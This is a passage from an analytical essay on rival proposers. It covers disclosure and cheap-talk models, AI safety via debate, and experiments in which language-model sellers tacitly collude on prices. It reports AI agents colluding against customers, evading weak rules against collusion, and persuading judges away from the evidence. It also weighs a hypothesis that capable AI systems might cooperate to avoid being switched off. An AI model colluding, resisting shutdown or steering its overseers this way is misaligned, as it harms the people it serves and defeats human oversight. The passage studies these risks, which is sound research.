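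The scheduler in these models knows everyone's preferences but must fill every slot, so it has less power than a gatekeeper that can reject every proposal. It gains because rival proposers must satisfy it before they can reach the voters. When the group is dividing a budget, the scheduler can gain a share of that budget. If winning a majority takes 20 of the 100 units available, rivals competing for the only slot can offer the scheduler up to 80.

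The difficulty of getting a proposal onto the agenda helps the chooser when the gatekeeper shares the chooser's preferences, because rivals then compete to offer what the chooser wants. The problem is then finding such a gatekeeper, whether a committee chair or an AI agent that screens drafts for a person.

### Who receives the surplus

Competition transfers the surplus to whoever receives the rivals' bids, and only some of these arrangements make that the chooser.

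| Arrangement | Who receives the surplus | Important conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed drafting cost, one proposer in place | That proposer | Rivals are no better and can see that it is there |
| The same, but the chooser pays the loser | The chooser, minus the cost of both drafts | Payments go only to serious drafts |
| One proposer builds quality | That proposer | The chooser cannot build quality itself |
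| Opposed proposers build quality | The chooser gets part, and drafting uses up much of the rest | Both could make a credible draft, and taking part is cheap |
| Rivals bid for the right to propose | The seller of the right, or nobody if the bids are wasted effort; a stronger bidder keeps some | The winner faces no rival draft |
| Rivals compete for a slot on the agenda | The gatekeeper, in money or in policy | Proposers would change their drafts to keep each other out |

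## What if the chooser cannot tell which draft is better?

In every model so far, the chooser could see how good each draft was. If the chooser can't compare the drafts, a proposer that offers the chooser better terms gives up part of its gain and wins no more often.

Suppose two proposers each offer to divide 100 units with the chooser, but their contracts are long and hard to compare. Four times in five, the chooser works out which contract gives it more. Otherwise it picks one at random. A proposer that keeps all 100 units therefore still wins 10% of the time and earns 10 units on average, so it has no reason to accept a lower average. In equilibrium the proposers vary their offers at random, each earns 10 on average, and the chooser gets the other 80.

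Adding proposers would not raise that figure. With ten proposers, each wins by luck 2% of the time and expects 2 units, so together they still expect 20. The chooser can gain only by reading the contracts better.

A proposer may also know something the chooser doesn't. Suppose the right policy for the chooser is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the status quo is 50. A lone proposer knows the right policy but wants one 10 higher. The chooser ends up 25 from the right policy on average if it always rejects the draft, but only 10 away if it always accepts. It therefore does better to accept a draft it knows is slanted, and the slant is the proposer's rent. A rival with the same knowledge could remove this rent, but only if the chooser has some reason to believe the rival.

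### Facts that a proposer can prove

In the easiest case, proposers can hide facts but can't lie about them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition then reveals everything the chooser needs to know.

Sometimes the chooser doesn't need competition. Suppose a contract has a running cost of 0, 10, 20 or 30, each equally likely. The drafter knows the cost and can either prove it or stay silent. If the chooser took silence to mean the average cost of 15, a drafter with a cost of 0 or 10 would gain by proving it. Silence would then mean 20 or 30, an average of 25, so a drafter with a cost of 20 would prove it too. Only a drafter with a cost of 30 has no reason to speak, so the chooser can infer from silence that the cost is 30.

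This reasoning requires a chooser that knows the contract has a running cost and knows which way the drafter would like to mislead it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is generally not enough to protect a chooser without such knowledge. For example, if two suppliers' contracts contain the same hidden cost, both gain from keeping quiet. Competition can replace the chooser's scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition by saying that the chooser learns the full truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the chooser to know it. For instance, a supplier whose contract has no running cost will want to point out the cost in its rival's.

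Scepticism can also fail because the drafter may really have nothing to disclose, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) explains. Suppose that half the time the drafter doesn't know the running cost and can't prove its ignorance. Drafters who know that the cost is 20 or 30 can then stay silent and be mistaken for ignorant ones. The cost averages about 18 when the drafter is silent, so a drafter who knows it is 30 gains about 12 units by saying nothing. An informed rival that can prove the cost would eliminate this gain.

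### Claims that nobody can check

Often a proposer can't prove what it knows. It might predict that a policy will reduce crime, for instance, and the chooser can only decide whether to believe it. Economists call such claims cheap talk, because a proposer loses nothing by making them and isn't bound by them.

The proposer that wants a policy 10 above the right one might instead only advise a chooser that can set any policy. If the chooser believed every number it heard, the adviser would always report a number 10 too high. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such an adviser can still be believable if it is vague. Here, it can credibly convey only whether the right policy is below or above 30. The chooser then picks 15 or 65, the middle of each range. An adviser that knows the right policy is exactly 30 wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to mislead. An adviser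 that wants a policy 25 or more above the right one can't credibly convey anything.

A second adviser with the same bias may add nothing. Suppose the right policy is 50 and both advisers want 60. If they report simultaneously, the chooser could follow the lower number. Neither adviser could then gain by exaggerating alone, and Ambrus and Takahashi prove in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that simultaneous reports can always be fully honest when the biases are in the same direction. But if the advisers speak in turn, the first can report 60 and the second has no reason to correct it. Krishna and Morgan prove in *A model of expertise* (2001) that a chooser who consults two experts in turn never gains from the second when both are biased in the same direction.

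If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. Two reports in sequence still never reveal everything, but a longer debate that allows rebuttal can.

### Rival experts in a legislature

Gilligan and Krehbiel applied these ideas to a legislature in 1989. Two committee members know the right policy. One wants it higher, the other wants it lower by the same amount, and the legislature decides under one of three rules:

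- Under the *open rule*, both members make recommendations and the legislature may adopt any policy.
- Under the *closed rule* described earlier, only one member drafts a bill, and the other just gives a speech.
- Under the *modified rule*, both members draft bills, and the legislature picks one of them or the status quo.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, prove that when the members are opposed, the legislature can get the full benefit of their knowledge under the modified and open rules, but never under the closed rule. The modified rule is the one with rival proposers and a chooser.

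The result depends on what the legislature does when the members disagree. Suppose one member wants a policy 10 above the right one and the other wants a policy 10 below it. Under the open rule, the first reports 55 and the second reports 50, so at least one is lying. The legislature could deter both lies by adopting 70. If the right policy is 50, the first member wants 60 and gains nothing by lying, since 50 and 70 are equally far from 60. If the right policy is 55, the second member wants 45 and is worse off with 70 than with the 55 that the truth would have brought. But it is hard to see why a legislature that has heard 50 and 55 would conclude that 70 is right. Gilligan and Krehbiel assumed instead that it would ignore contradictory advice and adopt 50, its best guess without any information. Under that assumption, the members reveal less when the right policy is anywhere near the middle.

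In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested the open and closed rules, and a version with a single adviser, on 320 students in Hong Kong. They did not test the modified rule, so the experiment covers competition between arguments but not between drafts. The table gives the average squared distance between the policy chosen and the right one, so 100 corresponds to a typical miss of 10. The predictions for two members follow Gilligan and Krehbiel.

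| Arrangement | Bias 10, predicted | Bias 10, observed | Bias 20, predicted | Bias 20, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 833 | – | 833 | – |
| One adviser | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two opposed advisers (open rule) | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
| One drafter, one opposed speaker (closed rule) | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

A lone adviser was far more informative than the theory predicts, much as lone proposers in the laboratory offer more than they have to, so a second adviser had less to add. The average error was lower with two advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant at either level of bias, and each average comes from only four sessions or groups. Participants usually followed a recommendation when they received only one, but when two recommendations conflicted, they sometimes ignored both and chose 50, which Battaglini and colleagues call a confusion effect.

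Under the closed rule, an informed drafter can keep much of its advantage over an opponent that can only talk. With a bias of 10, the legislature ended up with the drafter's favourite policy 60.5% of the time and with its own favourite only 3% of the time. With a bias of 20, the figures were 37% and about 2%, and the status quo remained in place much more often.

### Asking each expert a different question

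Most decisions have several dimensions. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that full honesty is then almost always possible with two or more experts, however strong their biases are. The chooser asks each expert only about matters on which that expert has no reason to mislead it.

In an example with the same structure as the games in Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, a city must decide whether to build a large or small hospital and whether to put it in the east or the west. Two experts know that a small hospital in the west would be best, but it is neither expert's first choice.

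| Rank | City | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | West, small | East, large | East, small |
| Second | West, large | West, small | West, small |
| Third | East, small | West, large | East, large |
| Worst | East, large | East, small | West, large |

The city asks expert 1 only about the site and expert 2 only about the size. If expert 1 expects expert 2 to answer "small", expert 1 prefers a small hospital in the west to a small one in the east. If expert 2 expects expert 1 to answer "west", expert 2 prefers a small hospital there to a large one. Both tell the truth, although either might have misled the city if asked about the whole plan.

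The method can fail when the possible answers have limits. Ambrus and Takahashi imagine a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to overspend on education and a right-wing analyst favours the military, so the policymaker asks the first about the military and the second about education. If one of them lies, the two answers can add up to more than the budget. The policymaker then knows that somebody lied but not who, and may have no response that deters both. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full honesty is impossible with a bounded range of answers if the analysts' biases are large enough and do not point in similar directions.

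In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, decision makers identified the true situation more often with two advisers than with one. Two advisers helped most when each could comment on only one dimension, so they could not contradict each other. In that case, decision makers followed the advice almost every time.

A chooser that must accept one whole draft can't use this method directly, because it can't take the site from one plan and the size from the other. It could ask for separate drafts on separate questions if it is allowed to split the decision.

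### When rivals choose what to find out

Proposers also decide what to investigate. In a model where senders choose which tests to run without knowing how they will turn out, and everybody sees the results, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can leave the chooser knowing less.

In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug suits them. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

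| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Both companies would do better if both revealed, because cautious patients would start buying. But if only one reveals, most patients learn that its drug does not suit them, and those who always buy something go to its rival. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, whereas a merged company would have told patients the truth.

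The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each then gains by exposing the other's failures, and in one equilibrium the companies reveal everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting *Blackwell-connected* if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can alone bring about any more informative result that the senders could produce together. They prove that a setting has this property if and only if competition never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the senders want. If colluding senders would reveal more, at least one of them must prefer that result and could bring it about alone. The reasoning is similar to that of Collina and colleagues' theorem, in which some company would gain by switching to an aligned model.

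A chooser could apply this by letting proposers test and criticise each other's drafts as well as describe their own. But the guarantee is only that competition does no worse than collusion, and it has several exceptions:

- Evidence may be expensive. If one proposer pays for it and all of them benefit, each may wait for another to pay. Costs can also favour rivals, however. Dewatripont and Tirole showed in 1999 that when gathering information takes effort, a principal does better with two opposed advocates than with one unbiased investigator.
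- Each proposer may be able to produce only part of the evidence. In one example, a maker of genetically modified food wants more safety research than it can do alone, but its competitor gains from public doubt and does none.
- If proposers speak in turn, each may stay silent because revealing one fact would provoke a rival to reveal another.
- A proposer may be able to bury its rivals' evidence under useless material. The model assumes that the chooser can read everything at no cost.

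Competition can also make proposers hurry. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news organisations can publish immediately or check their facts first. Good reporters check faster, so a delay can expose weak ones, and both organisations publish immediately unless they care enough about accuracy. An embargo that makes everyone publish at the same time reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. A common deadline for drafts might do the same.

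### AI systems that argue before a judge

The AI version of competition between experts is called debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

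Debate is meant to let the judge decide without understanding everything. Suppose one system argues that a 300-page contract has no hidden costs. Its opponent can point to a sentence on page 212 that reveals one, and the judge has to read only that sentence. Irving and colleagues compare this to complexity theory. A judge with limited time who listens to one adviser can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE. That class, thought to be much larger, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

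The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, which two debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Each question had one correct answer, so the debaters could not improve an offer as rival proposers can.

A weakness of the theory was that an honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with work that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even against a dishonest opponent that does exponentially more. Under the second-best rule, a much weaker rival does little to restrain the best proposer. If these protocols worked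 in practice, a weaker rival could at least expose the best proposer's false claims.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what else must be true before anyone could rely on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must mean being mostly honest. The agent must also stay honest once deployed, and the setting must tolerate some errors. Recent experiments mainly bear on the link between winning and honesty, since an honest side can't count on winning if arguments don't lead judges toward the truth.

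Hearing rival arguments does seem to help people judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had human judges assess factual claims about COVID-19 while two AI systems argued for and against each one. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The experiment tested rival arguments about a single claim, rather than a choice between rival drafts.

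*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusted for judges' beliefs before the debate, so that answers they already knew would not count as gains from debate. Human judges improved, but the results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Without this adjustment, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.85% to 90.40%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that drop could be due to chance. Here too, the debaters argued over the answer to a question rather than writing competing plans.

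*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain why results differ. One AI system answered a coding or logic problem, another criticised the answer, and a weaker one judged, so there was only one draft. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in two pairings, in which the critic was only about as good as the judge. In those pairings, the judge checked the answer far less often, by tens of percentage points, once the critic joined in. Like the Hong Kong participants who ignored conflicting advice, these judges made less use of the information they had when they heard from someone else. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer rounds.

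Persuasive skill can also pull judges away from the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports the result in its title from debates in which the style of a speech can change while its evidence and conclusion stay the same. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), AI systems argued both sides of subjective questions and were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This would help a chooser if those beliefs were right, but it would do harm if the debaters shared a mistaken belief, especially if an AI judge shared it too. The experiment tested rival positions rather than drafts, and it could not measure the judges' accuracy because the questions had no correct answers.

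The debaters in these experiments couldn't change the terms they were offering, so the experiments don't measure how much surplus a chooser would gain from debate. The example of the two long contracts gives a rough estimate. A chooser that picks the better contract 85% of the time gets 70 of the 100 units, and one that picks it 90% of the time gets 80. If debate raised a chooser's accuracy as much as it raised GPT-5.2's, the chooser would gain about 11 units, because both proposers would have to offer more. If its accuracy fell as much as Claude Sonnet 4's did, it would lose about 13. These figures assume that the chooser is just as likely to miss a large difference between the contracts as a small one. If it notices large differences more easily, poor offers would win less often and the chooser would get more.

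## When do rival proposers stop competing?

Two equal proposers that meet only once compete away nearly all of the surplus, because one that offers less than its rival loses. Proposers that expect to meet again can keep more of the surplus by tacitly colluding.

### How much patience it takes

Suppose n equal proposers face the same chooser every month, with 100 units to divide each time. They all offer the chooser almost nothing and the chooser picks one at random, so each earns about 100/n a month on average. Any of them could offer slightly more, win for certain and keep nearly all 100 that month. But once one does, they all compete fully from then on, and every proposer's earnings fall to zero.

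Let δ be the weight that a proposer puts on the next round compared with the current one. It is close to 1 for a patient proposer that is almost sure of another round, and lower if the proposer is impatient or the rounds might end. Holding back for good is worth

100/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (100/n) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth 100, once. Holding back therefore pays when δ is at least 1 − 1/n.

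Two proposers can keep colluding if each gives next month's earnings at least 0.5 times the weight of this month's. At exactly 0.5, earning 50 units a month is worth 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which totals the 100 that a proposer could take at once. With five proposers, each earns only 20 a month by holding back, so the required weight rises to 0.8, and with ten it is 0.9. Extra rivals therefore make collusion harder, but very patient proposers could in theory sustain it even in a large group.

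When the condition holds, proposers can keep holding back, but they may never start. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, and they have to reach the more profitable equilibrium without discussing it. In the experiments with people, pairs often managed this, but groups of four mostly did not.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for two sellers. Let C be what a seller earns per round while both hold back, D what it earns in the round when it undercuts, and N what it earns per round once competition returns. For collusion to last, each seller must give the next round's earnings a weight of at least (D − C)/(D − N) relative to this round's. Collusion fails if either seller is too impatient, however patient the other is.

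### Secrecy, large decisions and changing rivals

A proposer that undercuts loses future earnings only if its rivals find out. Keppo and colleagues show that if a rival notices with probability ρ, the required weight for two proposers dividing 100 units becomes 1/(1 + ρ). It is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten.

A chooser can make undercutting harder to notice by keeping offers secret. A proposer still knows when it has lost, but it would lose half the time even if both were holding back. A run of losses would eventually make it suspicious, since five in a row happen by chance only 3% of the time. If the chooser publishes the winning terms, perhaps to show that it chose fairly, the loser can see whether it was undercut, which helps the rivals police each other.

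Irregular large decisions also weaken collusion. Suppose two proposers each value a payoff next month at 0.9 of the same payoff this month. In an ordinary month, holding back is worth 500 and undercutting is worth 100, so they share. If 1,000 units are at stake one month, holding back is worth 950 (500 that month plus 450 for all later months), while undercutting is worth 1,000. The proposers therefore compete for the large decision, even though they would have shared the small ones.

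Long gaps between decisions have a similar effect. A proposer who gives next month a weight of 0.95 gives next year a weight of about 0.54 and the year after about 0.29. Two such proposers could only just keep avoiding competition if the chooser decided once a year, and could not if it decided every two years. A chooser could therefore gain by combining many small decisions into a few large ones.

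Proposers are less likely to stop competing when their rivals change between rounds, because a new rival has no reason to punish a proposer for competing earlier. If a proposer gives the next round a weight of 0.9 but has only an even chance of meeting the same rival in it, the effective weight is 0.45. That is too low for two proposers to stop competing, unless new rivals learn how each proposer has behaved.

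### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let copies of a simple program set prices against each other. The program used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. Nobody told the copies to collude, but prices settled above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for several rounds, then gradually returned to the high price. But these programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so economists doubted that they mattered much in practice.

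Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. GPT-4 set the price for each of two sellers over 300 rounds. The researchers told it in everyday language to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Each seller saw both sellers' past prices but could not send messages and was not told that its rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

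Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound completed runs and replaced a seller's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that would maximise the sellers' joint profit.

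Their auction experiment is closer to competition between proposers. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. In theory both should bid the full value, like two proposers that each offer all 100 units. They nearly did when told that higher bids win more often. When they were told instead that lower winning bids leave more profit, each earned 11.5% of the item's value per round on average, which left the seller about 77%.

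### Which differences break collusion?

Most early experiments used identical sellers. Keppo and colleagues varied one feature at a time in the same kind of market, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They ran each version ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They set each seller's patience in its instructions, with a weight on the next round of 0.95 for patient sellers and zero for short-sighted ones.

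| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
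| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and data match the theory. In one run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 when the rival tried a higher price. The rival then cut its price to 1.55 and took more of the customers.

A difference in ability gave customers almost no protection. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle as two large models, but the price ended up nearly as high. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model held a steady price until the smaller one learned to follow, and then priced slightly below it. Under the second-best rule, a weaker rival limits what the best proposer can keep, but here the weaker rival helped keep the price high.

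The figures for three, four and five sellers understate how far prices were above the competitive level, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The next table gives a separate competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Price that maximises joint profit | Price reached | Above competitive price |
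|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the price that a single owner of all three firms would have chosen. Prices fell with four and five sellers, and groups of five never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. Even so, the lowest of the five prices in the final round averaged about 15% above the competitive level. Groups of four people who could not communicate had competed much harder, although in a market where the cheapest seller won every customer.

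Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each version five times. Two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, which was more than would have been best even for them. Unequal patience reduced the markup to 36%, and unequal data reduced it to 42%. Each drop was at least as large as with the DeepSeek model, but prices started much higher.

### Models from different developers

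None of the experiments so far put language models from different developers in the same market. Fish and colleagues did give two copies of GPT-4 different instructions, and both still priced above the competitive level. The copy with the more competitive instructions charged less and earned more.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as firms that chose how much of several goods to produce. It follows *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which language models divided up markets without being told to and without communicating directly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded the division from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), relative to what competing firms would have produced.

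| Same model twice | Average grade | Models from different developers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

The mixed pairs colluded at least as much as the identical ones. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, so the small differences between pairs mean little, but the results show no sign that a second developer reduced collusion.

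A larger experiment found that the combination of models matters. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. On Lee's index, 0 means the sellers earned what competing sellers would, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

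| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The market with one seller from each developer came close to full competition, with an index of 0.02 against an average of 0.40 for the four single-model markets. But two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers together colluded more than either model did with copies of itself. The GPT markets also scored low, but because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides.

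The fully mixed market is the most encouraging result for a chooser, but it comes from only one combination of small models. Ten of its 20 runs ended near the competitive level, seven showed partial collusion and three ended near monopoly. Some of the other mixtures were more competitive than their single-model markets and some were less, but none of these differences was statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

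Fear of punishment does not explain well why prices stayed high. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices came down over about 30 rounds, and then these two models nearly stopped responding to rivals. After being undercut, they cut their own price in the next round only about one time in five. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged six cents less than Gemini and took a larger share of the profit for the rest of the run. A seller could therefore have undercut by more with little risk of retaliation, but prices stayed high. Secret offers and changing rivals work by making punishment less likely, so they may be less effective against systems that avoid undercutting out of habit.

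### Can instructions prevent it?

Telling proposers not to collude worked for GPT-5 Mini in one market but not in another. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, prices for two patient GPT-5 Mini sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their firms a written rule against collusion and dividing markets, but the average grade barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.02, and for pairs of GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Proposers also normally get their instructions from their owners, who gain from collusion, rather than from the chooser.

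Monitoring worked better. When a separate program monitored production figures and issued warnings and fines, the average grade fell to 1.82 and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A chooser that receives policy drafts has no equivalent figures to monitor unless it can estimate how good an offer each proposer could have made.

Developers increasingly let AI systems improve their own instructions, which may make collusion steadier. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, let a language model revise the instructions of two sellers after each set of markets. After three revisions, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The improvement carried over to markets with different demand. The revised instructions recommended keeping price gaps stable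 and avoiding ties. But both sellers used the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that rivals tuned by separate companies would end up with compatible instructions.

### Would advanced AI systems need to communicate?

All of this collusion developed over many rounds. Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems much more capable than people would coordinate in a single meeting, without exchanging messages, by each working out what the others would do.

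Eric Drexler argues that designers can avoid collusion among proposers. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints an argument from 2019, competing AI systems draft plans, others look for faults, and people choose. Collusion is hardest when many different systems have limited contact, decide only once and know little about each other's situation, and when one defector is enough to expose the rest. Drexler's main point is that designers have ordinary reasons to prefer these conditions. Varied proposers produce better ideas, and critics catch mistakes. A fixed model that keeps no record of earlier cases treats each case as a single decision, so it has no future gains to protect by colluding.

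The case against Drexler is strongest when it doesn't rely on repeated play. Suppose two proposers meet once to divide 100 units, and each can hold back or compete. If both hold back, each expects 50. If both compete, they earn nothing, and if only one competes, it takes nearly everything. The usual reasoning is that each should compete whatever the other does. But suppose each believes the other reasons as it does and will make the same choice with probability p. Holding back is then worth 50p and competing is worth 100 × (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is at least 2/3. With five proposers, the chance that all the others make the same choice must be at least 5/6.

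This argument treats a proposer's own choice as evidence about its rival's. Many decision theorists reject that step, because holding back does not cause the rival to hold back. But if capable systems reason this way, secrecy and single meetings will not keep them competing.

Even systems that are not alike might predict each other well enough for each to cooperate on condition that the others do too, while people could not predict any of them. Systems with unrelated goals could also cooperate, because both could prefer an even chance of getting their way to letting people switch them both off. They would have nothing to gain only if their goals were exactly opposite, and developers cannot yet control a system's goals that precisely. On this view, a designer who has blocked every known route to cooperation should still expect much smarter systems to find another.

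Drexler replies that general claims about smart entities do not address the specific conditions he proposes, and that ruling out a promising approach would take something like a theorem. Defectors already make large conspiracies difficult for people, and developers can deliberately make AI systems differ. He also objects to picturing every capable system as a mind with its own long-term plans. A system could be superhuman at a task without having any goal that collusion would serve.

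Nobody should expect a proof that very capable systems would or would not cooperate with one another, because groups of both kinds are possible and the outcome depends on which kind training produces. Sceptics can accept that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but they doubt that such systems could do enough before stronger ones arrive. Drexler thinks they could, because systems with limited tasks can already help with engineering design, planning and testing defences.

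Another objection is that too little variety may be available. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that a few large laboratories each run many copies of one big model, whereas Drexler had imagined a wide range of specialised services. Copies that receive the same input may give the same misleading answer without planning to, so a chooser should usually count them as one source. A middle position is that large, carefully varied groups could resist collusion, but two very capable systems facing only each other, as in debate, probably would not.

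The pricing experiments can't settle this dispute, but they show that identical systems don't always coordinate and that systems from different developers can. Four copies of the same GPT model failed to settle on a price in all 20 of Lee's runs, while Gemini and Claude settled near the monopoly price in 19 runs out of 20. These were small models in repeated markets with visible prices, conditions that Drexler advises designers to avoid.

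### From prices to policy drafts

In some ways, the pricing markets made collusion easier than a contest between drafts would, because a seller that undercut its rivals won only some of their customers. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Under the general condition above, sellers would need a weight of about 0.54 to resist that price cut. Four proposers dividing 100 units would need 0.75, because the winner gets all 100.

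Sellers also had many rounds to learn. Keppo and colleagues' two patient sellers took about 95 rounds to reach a common price and then kept to it for another 100. A legislature that considers a few major bills a year would need decades to go through that many rounds. A company that asks several AI systems for purchasing plans every day would need only months, if the systems could remember earlier rounds and see each other's offers.

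A long draft is also harder to judge than a price, which is a single number, so a proposer would find it hard to tell whether a rival was holding back. Proposers might find it easier to divide the work by subject, as the language models did when they divided markets. If one system wrote serious drafts only on housing and another only on tax, the chooser would receive several drafts on each subject, but only one would be good.

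The sellers cared only about profit, while some proposers care about policy. In the earlier example, the chooser is at 0, the proposers are at 5 and 4, and the winner gets a prize worth a tenth of a step. If the proposers meet once, the prize makes them compete until policy reaches 0. If the same proposers meet repeatedly, each can gain at most 0.05 of a step by undercutting, and then loses 3 steps of policy in every later round. A weight on the future of less than 0.02 is then enough to keep policy at 3 despite the prize.

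Proposers on opposite sides of the chooser have no such shared gain when there is only one issue, since any move away from 0 that helps one hurts the other. With two issues, they can both gain by trading. In the earlier two-issue example, A wants 5 and 0, B wants 0 and 5, and the chooser wants 0 on both. Suppose the chooser will accept anything within 3 units of its ideal. Competition leads to 0 on both issues, which leaves A and B each 5 units from their ideals. If both instead proposed 2.1 on each issue, each would be about 3.6 units away, and the chooser would be only slightly better off than under the status quo.

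## What happened where real institutions admitted rival proposals?

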